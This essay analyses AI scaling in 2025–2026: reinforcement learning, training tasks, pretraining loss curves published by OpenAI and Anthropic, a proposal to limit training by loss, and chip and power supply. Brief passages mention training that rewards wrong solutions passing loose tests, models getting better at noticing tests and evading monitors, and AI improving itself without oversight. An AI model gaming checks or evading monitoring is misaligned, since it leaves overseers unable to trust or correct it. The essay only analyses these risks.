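By Ord's rule, each of these increases helps as much as letting the model reason three times as long. A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that its reinforcement learning already used as much compute as pretraining. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before the easy gains ran out.

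The estimate rests mainly on OpenAI's charts for one mathematics test, and the company removed the numbers from the compute axis of its o1 chart. The estimate also implies a much shallower curve than ScaleRL's. A rise from 20% to 80% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute gives a B of about 0.3 if the ceiling is 100%, compared with about 2 for ScaleRL. The two figures are hard to compare, because ScaleRL's curve describes how quickly one small model learns what it can from a fixed set of problems.

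Progress did not slow after Ord's warning. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5 has 150 points and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, has 162.5. This continues the earlier trend. Training most of the 2026 Claude models, including reinforcement learning, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord may be right that multiplying compute is a poor way to improve a model, but laboratories evidently had other ways, such as better methods, better tasks and longer reasoning.

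### Environments and expert data

A task for an AI agent needs an environment, which consists of a goal, software that the model can operate and an automatic check. For example, a developer might take a working program, delete one feature and ask the model to restore it, using the program's own tests as the check. Loose tests are harmful because training then rewards wrong solutions that pass them.

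Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes how suppliers have moved towards harder and more specialised work. OpenAI's Project Mercury has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI used to rely on large numbers of casual workers but now hires qualified experts. The start-up Mechanize turns real software into difficult training environments. This approach can work only while some human expert is better than the model.

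There are few public figures on how much laboratories spend on tasks. The best indication is still the combined revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which Millidge puts at about $2 billion a year. OpenAI alone was on track to spend about $9 billion on research and training compute in 2025. The $2 billion leaves out other suppliers and whatever the laboratories build themselves, but the comparison suggests that laboratories still spend much more on compute than on tasks.

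Low spending could mean that good tasks are cheap, or that nobody can produce enough of them. Some people took the second view and expected a leap in ability once better environments arrived. They argued that laboratories had increased the compute for reinforcement learning but used it on very poor environments. Redwood Research summarised this argument but doubted it, and later evidence supports its doubts. Environments have probably improved a good deal, yet the best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models.

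### Whether progress sped up

That line has been steeper since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change on four measures: the index itself; METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate; a combination of several mathematics tests; and WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

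Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improved by 14 index points a year and earlier models by 6.

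WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that laboratories have not trained models for those conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend might not be visible. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are easy to write.

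The timing also doesn't quite fit an explanation based on reinforcement learning. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Laboratories also began using longer reasoning and more compute to run their models at about the same time as they increased reinforcement learning, so the trend cannot show how much each contributed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a point on an index of general capability has no fixed meaning, and that a shared flaw could have produced the acceleration in both the index and METR's measure.

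A different analysis by Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as o1 with GPT-4o. On three tests of mathematics and science, the early reasoning models did about as well as ordinary models would have with ten times the pretraining compute. This comparison is stronger evidence that the new training helped, though only on subjects that suited it.

### One jump for each laboratory

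In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the overall trend hides differences between companies. OpenAI accounted for almost all of the acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025, and many people attributed that change to AI agents that had begun to help with AI research.

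Nostalgebraist argues that if agents had sped up the whole field, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original rate, but it isn't. Each company's rate of progress doubled only once. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

Epoch AI's scores for individual models fit the timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. The company's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised the score by more than seven points in February 2025, but the rate over the next seven months was only about 9 points a year. Having a reasoning model was therefore not enough to produce the faster trend, which is consistent with a later increase in scale. The evidence is thin because Claude Fable 5 alone accounts for almost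 a third of the rise after September 2025. Help from AI agents could also have contributed to the faster rise at Anthropic without doubling the rate everywhere.

The distinction matters for forecasts. If each doubling came from adopting a new training method, a laboratory gets that doubling only once, and the faster rate lasts only as long as the method keeps giving returns. Help from AI agents, by contrast, could grow as the agents improve.

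### Too few chips or too few tasks

One view is that compute limits reinforcement learning because each attempt uses so much. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and each attempt takes a million tokens, a step with 768 attempts takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or two days on an eight-H100 server. A thousand steps would take as much compute as training Chinchilla, or six years on the same server. A large laboratory would have enough compute for many such runs, but longer tasks would require more, and an agent that spends a month on a project gets very little feedback for the compute it uses.

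Others think tasks are the scarcer input, because skills learned by trial and error transfer so little to other tasks. Ord notes that training one of DeepMind's early game-playing systems on a new Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another, and that DeepMind's Go program, though far better than any person at Go, could not play noughts and crosses against a child. Language models start from much broader knowledge, but Forethought still thinks skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer only to a fairly limited extent. If that continues, plenty of programming exercises might not be enough to automate AI research. Automation might also require environments or screen recordings for most parts of a researcher's job, including judging which experiments are worth running.

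The WeirdML V2 results fit this second view, but OpenAI's sudden success on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against it. Developers may have trained on similar games, however, so that success does not show how far the skills would transfer to tasks such as running a laboratory.

The shortages of tasks and compute are connected. If training on one skill does little to improve others, a developer needs separate tasks for each skill, and more chips to run the attempts at them. If it improves many others, a modest collection of tasks could be enough, and compute would become the main limit. A small group can avoid much of both problems by choosing one narrow skill, as the developers of VibeThinker-1.5B did. But superintelligence requires nearly all skills, and a group that trained for them one at a time would need thousands of task collections, most of them unpublished.

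## The training-loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

By early 2025 many people thought that pretraining was no longer producing worthwhile gains. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) noted that scaling up training had run into difficulties since GPT-4, and that companies had turned to giving their models more computing time to answer. Developers might have run short of good text, or they might have failed to get larger training runs to work. Outsiders could not tell which, because the leading laboratories kept their pretraining losses secret. Two of them published their losses in late 2026.

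### What OpenAI published

OpenAI published first, on 22 November, with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper gives the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. All the models predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

The table converts some of these losses into probabilities, using values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. Raising e to minus the loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the right tokens.

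| Model | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Going from 40% to 47% takes a much larger relative improvement on the hard tokens, because most tokens in a program are easy to predict. Suppose a model gives four tokens out of five a probability of 99%. To reach an average loss of 0.91, it must give the fifth token about 1.1%. To reach 0.76, it must give it 2.3%, about twice as much. The hard tokens are often the ones that depend on understanding what the program is for.

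Pachocki argued that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on an ability that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program can store a token in fewer bits if a model assigned it a higher probability. OpenAI's code would take up about 1.31 bits per token using a model with a loss of 0.91, and about 1.10 using one with a loss of 0.76. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

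### Equal loss and different ability

The loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

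GPT-4o and o3 show how much capability can change while the loss stays the same. The scores below come from AECI, a capability index that gives results close to Epoch AI's. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o, a gain that would take more than three and a half years at the rate of progress of models without reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the other three models, yet scored 12 points below o3. Better pretraining still helped, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o.

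Anthropic saw the same thing in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that AI as a whole has stalled, though it is much better evidence about pretraining alone.

### The fall in 2026

OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, one before a turning point and one after it. The lines fit best with the turning point in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR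 puts the ratio at roughly 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend.

A lab would need five or six months at the newer rate, or about three years at the older one, to get from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities.

The loss fell unevenly before 2026. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the loss fell by 0.08 in at most fifteen months. That is about three times the average rate for the whole period, and possibly much more. The loss then stayed flat for nearly three years. The fall in 2026 therefore looks partly like a return to the earlier pace, and the factor of seven comes from comparing it with a period when the loss was mostly flat.

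OpenAI's scores on the capability indexes did not track its loss. Their growth sped up in 2024, while the loss was flat. When the loss started to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own showed a change of trend. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason on 5 December. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra tokens for reasoning. Both abilities improve test scores, because the tests let a model write as much as it needs, but only the first affects the loss. OpenAI may have improved mostly in reasoning during one period and mostly in prediction during another.

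METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. If the two kinds of progress add up and the total stayed on trend in 2026, the explanation implies that models' improvement in using extra tokens slowed just as pretraining recovered, which would be worth checking.

### Whether the fall is real

Ord says the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says its test sample is small. A small sample makes the exact level of the loss uncertain, but it matters less for comparisons between models, because they all predict the same tokens and an unusually hard file raises the loss for all of them.

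A change of tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, could distort the comparison more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same one, and GPT-4o used a newer one with about twice as many possible tokens. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer and longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokeniser produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, a model no better than GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement that the chart doesn't show.

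OpenAI may have corrected for this. If it didn't, the flat years were less flat than they look. A tokeniser change could explain the steep fall two years later only if OpenAI switched again around the beginning of 2026, this time to a tokeniser with shorter tokens. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is unaffected because both models used the same tokeniser.

The choice of text is harder to dismiss. A developer can lower the loss on program code by putting more code into the training text, even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions adjusting the share of code as an example of the dull work that still produces gains. Some of the fall in loss could therefore come from an improvement in coding more than in general ability.

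### Where the improvement came from

More compute is the simplest explanation. In the middle of the flat period, OpenAI made GPT-4.5 much larger and got a clearly lower loss, which supports this explanation. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the later fall only brought OpenAI's regular models to a level it had already reached with an expensive one. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

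*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, combines this with a delay, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, as people in the field widely knew. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's turning point. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied all its accumulated improvements, and then used chips it hadn't been able to use well before. Outsiders usually estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months, and five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, so there was time for another scale-up.

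gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for omitting it. A rough calculation suggests that it could be enough. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.18. The minimum for OpenAI's code is uncertain. If it is 0.3, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 5 times as much effective compute, and if it is 0.6, about 40 times. Two years of software progress at between twofold and tenfold a year would supply 4 to 100 times. The exponent comes from older models trained on web text, so these multiples are only a guide, but they suggest that the delayed work could explain most or all of the fall even without larger runs.

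That delayed work would include both better algorithms and better text. The OpenAI curve can't show how much each contributed. In Patel and Han's small experiments, newer text saved about three times as much compute as newer recipes, which is some reason to think text contributed a good deal.

AI systems may also have helped with the research. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to it. But this is a forecast, and AI is a weaker explanation for the turning point in February 2026 because of the timing. A model finished around then would have started training months earlier, using methods that people had mostly developed in 2024 and 2025, when AI agents were much less capable. AI could have contributed more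 to the later part of the decline. METR's review of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is better evidence on that question than a loss curve.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December Jared Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which goes back to Claude 1 in 2023. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), the curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier models and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

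Anthropic measured its losses on its own code, so the two companies' loss values can't be compared directly, though the slopes of the curves are somewhat more informative. In an update to its analysis, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than in OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

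This fits gw's explanation quite well. If OpenAI had a problem of its own with large runs, other laboratories would have kept improving in the meantime and would show a smaller change afterwards. A general speed-up from AI help would more likely appear at both companies, and the faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026 may be partly due to such a speed-up.

Anthropic's curve, together with McCandlish's disclosure about training compute, is also evidence that better methods and text can lower loss a lot without enormous training runs. The models with the lowest losses may be exceptions, since they could be the large ones that the disclosure left out.

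### Whether text had run out

The supply of good text was evidently not a fixed barrier to pretraining for either company between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic's loss kept falling, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 during OpenAI's flat period, and OpenAI's loss then fell faster than before. If a shortage of good text had stopped pretraining from improving, every large laboratory should have stalled at about the same time, since they all draw on much the same web, and stayed stalled until somebody found a new source.

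This agrees with estimates that enough text exists for training runs well above 10²⁶ FLOP. Most laboratories that complained of a shortage in 2025 probably lacked enough high-quality text, and they could respond by filtering less strictly, repeating the best pages or having models rewrite them.

The curves do not show how much those remedies helped or what they cost. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their newer models largely on text that other models had written, or on licensed text that nobody else can use. A model's loss can fall because its developer overcame a data shortage at great expense, and outsiders cannot tell this apart from a case where there was no shortage.

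Code is also the most favourable kind of text for the optimistic view, because developers can generate many programs and run them to see which work. They have no such test for a history essay, so the loss on ordinary prose might fall more slowly. But OpenAI's results refute the strong claim that pretraining as a whole had hit a wall about as directly as outsiders could expect. The weaker claim that good text is becoming more expensive to obtain is still plausible.

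### Using loss to slow development down

Pachocki published the curve partly to propose a way of pacing AI development, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not go beyond a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects the current tools to work less well as the loss falls, and models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them.

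Unlike the FLOP thresholds in current laws, a limit based on loss would not go out of date as training becomes more efficient. A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus considered loss a better basis than compute for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

Kaplan also wanted to help develop shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of a limit based on loss:

- Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would treat GPT-4o and o3 as nearly the same model.
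- A developer can shift the number by changing the training mixture or the format of the test.
- A limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more from reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model stronger.

Using the same loss figure for every company would also be unfair because their tokenisers differ. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If one company's tokeniser produced 1.3 times as many tokens from the same code, its model would have a loss of 0.58 when it predicted the code exactly as well as another company's model with a loss of 0.76. It would appear to have passed Pachocki's range before it had actually reached it. Measuring loss per character would fix this. Several people at OpenAI quickly replied that the adjustment was easy and that they had not yet proposed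 a specific rule.

Cheating is a more serious problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the proposal, argued in a comment that a laboratory could easily raise a model's loss to stay within the limit while barely harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim replied that loss is harder to manipulate this way than most other measures, although a laboratory could do it by deliberately sabotaging its result on a known test. An outside evaluator could make such sabotage harder by keeping the choice of test text secret.

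Nobody knows where to put the limit, either. Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki says he doesn't know what models will be able to do between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for those abilities today.

Kaplan would track several things together, including AI's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. Kaplan's main concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight, and a loss limit would not address much of that risk because research could continue while training paused.

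Stein-Perlman makes the same objection more strongly. Laboratories under a limit would keep discovering better ways to train, so the compute needed to exceed the limit would fall each month. Anyone who stole the methods, or read them after publication, could then exceed it with fewer chips than the laboratories would have needed at the start. Stein-Perlman would rather cap laboratories' compute, which would slow the experiments as well as the final runs.

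## Chips, power and money for large clusters

The compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the cost of training had risen 3.5-fold a year, and that since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips had bought about 49% more performance every year. Together those rates multiply to 5.2, so most of the growth has come from higher spending and the rest from better chips. People who expect compute to be the binding constraint argue that supplies of chips, electricity and above all money cannot keep growing at this pace.

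### The largest sites

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). Its chips can do about as much arithmetic per second as 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the ceiling for most of the Claude models of 2026, in about two days, and repeat Grok 4's training in ten.

In August 2024, the AI data center with the most computing power was a Google site in Nebraska, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power had since doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record for electrical capacity doubles only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

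The biggest sites now approach a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. A site of that size takes about two years to build, so most of what will be running in early 2028 is already under construction. The largest site planned for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion in fourteen months implies that the largest site's computing capacity doubles in nearly eleven months, noticeably slower than the trend.

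### Why bigger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that large projects would slow the growth of compute because what they need takes longer to obtain, which lengthens the time between planning a new model and releasing it.

| What the laboratory must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
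| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Greatly expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors will probably pay for a tenfold increase, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next one. They could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but a mistake on that scale would be ruinous.

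If a tenfold expansion, such as from $3 billion to $30 billion, takes a year and a half, compute can grow 4.6-fold a year. If it takes two and a half years, the rate falls to 2.5-fold, and at four and a half years, the time needed for a new chip factory, it falls to 1.7-fold. These rates assume that investors wait for each stage to finish and then decide immediately on the next.

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, and growth of 2.2-fold a year would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The combined delays from successive stages moved that date to about 2035.

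That slowdown hasn't appeared in the laboratories' spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put annual growth in compute spending at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Some projects also go much faster than the table suggests. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days. A laboratory can also avoid the wait by using chips that another company has already installed, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it agreed to rent that entire site from its rival.

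### The forecast for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4. The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

| Limit | What one developer might have by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
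|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | No fixed supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last limit is the delay from training steps that must happen in order. The program adjusts the parameters after each batch of text and cannot finish the next batch until it has done so. Each batch must pass through every layer in turn, and the chips exchange results at each one. More chips can process a bigger batch, but beyond a certain size, bigger batches improve the model little more. These delays would therefore eventually limit the size of a nine-month run, though only at a size far above the forecast.

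The researchers expected power to run short first. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 1,700 watts each including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. By 2030 the researchers expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

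Power supply has kept up so far. If the largest site is now close to a gigawatt and capacity keeps doubling every ten months, a single site will reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029. The forecast also put American AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts by 2030, which looks low now that AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide.

Chip supply has also grown about as fast as expected. In the forecast, chip production rises 30% to 100% a year and new chips get 44% faster each year, so the computing power of new chips grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 annually. Since 2024, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year. Under the forecast, the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents for one laboratory to get the 20 million it required. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and if the total keeps tripling annually, it will pass 100 million in mid-2027.

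There is less evidence about data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock of human-written text. The forecast relied on images and video to make up the difference, but no developer has publicly shown that these can replace text on that scale.

The forecast was of how large training runs could be, and most laboratories have used less compute than they could have. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less compute than Grok 4, even though far bigger runs were feasible. Grok 4's run is the largest with a public estimate, and reaching the forecast size by the end of 2030 would take a run 400 times larger, which means growth of about threefold a year.

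### Who uses the world's chips

Final training runs use only a small part of the world's AI chips, and the leading laboratories together have so far used less than half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier. That was 10% to 15% of the world total in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%, and the share was probably still below half with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

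The estimates for Google and Meta are especially rough because they divide their chips among many uses. Epoch AI later estimated Google DeepMind's share at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their combined compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share would grow by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and more than 80% in five. After that, they couldn't keep growing faster than the world total, because hardly any other chips would be left.

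To keep growing fourfold a year, they would then need the entire industry to grow that fast. With chip performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold annually. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) forecasts that the largest data-centre builders will spend over $1 trillion in 2027. If spending then grew 2.7-fold a year, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of the world's current output. That could happen only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

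### Shortages in 2026

Customers also want more compute than the laboratories have. In April, Albergotti's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) reported that several frontier laboratories feared they had bought too little compute. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to free chips for other work. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described usage limits and outages for Anthropic's paying customers. A laboratory has to order capacity before it knows how many customers it will have, and ordering too much is expensive.

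Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure comes from indirect evidence, such as the number of tokens Google processes. Agents strain capacity further because they work with long documents and programs, which make the chips read more stored numbers for each token they generate. Nvidia's newest chips could together generate about 20 billion tokens a second if every request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000.

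Serving users competes with research for computing power. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving customers. If the total budget grew fourfold in a year and the cost of serving users grew tenfold, serving them would take nearly all of it. Efficiency gains make that unlikely. By Epoch AI's measure, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the same computing power could do almost 1.8 times as much of this work. Laboratories can also raise prices or limit use, as Anthropic did.

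Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the shortage is temporary, because a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way and the surge in demand came mostly from software development. Still, the shortage shows that compute was already limiting the laboratories in 2026, although its immediate effect was to limit how many people they could serve. If demand had been lower, they might have run experiments on some of the chips that served customers.

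### Nesov's slowdown

Vladimir Nesov's forecast in *Slowdown After 2028* starts from the cost of individual training systems. The system OpenAI planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, would be about 160 times as fast as GPT-4's 2022 cluster, an increase of 3.55-fold a year. Nesov estimated that the Abilene system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion and that the cost of leading systems was growing 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

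Nesov thought the first price barely plausible and the second impossible unless AI had become an enormous commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, which Nesov put at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but another 2,000-fold increase would then take until about 2050. At Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49-fold a year, that second increase would take 19 years instead of 22.

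The first part of the forecast was accurate. Nesov expected Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's list of data centres showed the site reaching 1 million H100-equivalents in November.

A commenter on the essay expected a milder slowdown. Even with flat spending, factories might make 30% more chips each year and the hardware might improve by 20%, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. The commenter added that Nvidia could cut its very high profit margins. Nesov replied that eliminating them would save less than three years and could only be done once.

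Another commenter agreed with the forecast but expected AI progress itself to slow only in 2031 or 2032, because laboratories need time to learn how to use larger clusters and would keep finding better algorithms with the chips they had.

### From slower compute to later abilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how long a slowdown would delay new abilities. They used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments that also use compute. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, then

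growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The ratio λ/β is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually results from 1% more compute for experiments. Whitfill and his colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long through bigger training runs and another 2.7 times through better algorithms, or 7.7 times in all. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

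One test of the link between training compute and the time horizon compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Each family used nearly the same methods throughout, so its models differed mainly in compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, but the test covered only two families, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability would be seven years, because higher reliability arrives later and more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the gains from compute also diminish as compute grows, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

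The model assumes that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI has since found that time horizons began growing faster when reasoning models arrived, which weakens the claim that time horizons must rise in proportion to compute. The faster trend also makes the dates in both scenarios look too late. The model also leaves out researchers' work as an input. Adding it makes little difference if the researchers are human, since halving the growth of compute would still cut progress by about 45%. The model does not cover AI that automates research.

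### New money, better chips and software

Nesov's forecast depends most on the limit to spending, and the evidence about that limit has changed since 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. Spread over five years, a $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year before interest and electricity. The two companies could not afford that in 2026, but they might by 2030 if revenue grows at even a fraction of its recent rate. However, this growth could be a temporary surge caused by programming agents, as You and Bye warn.

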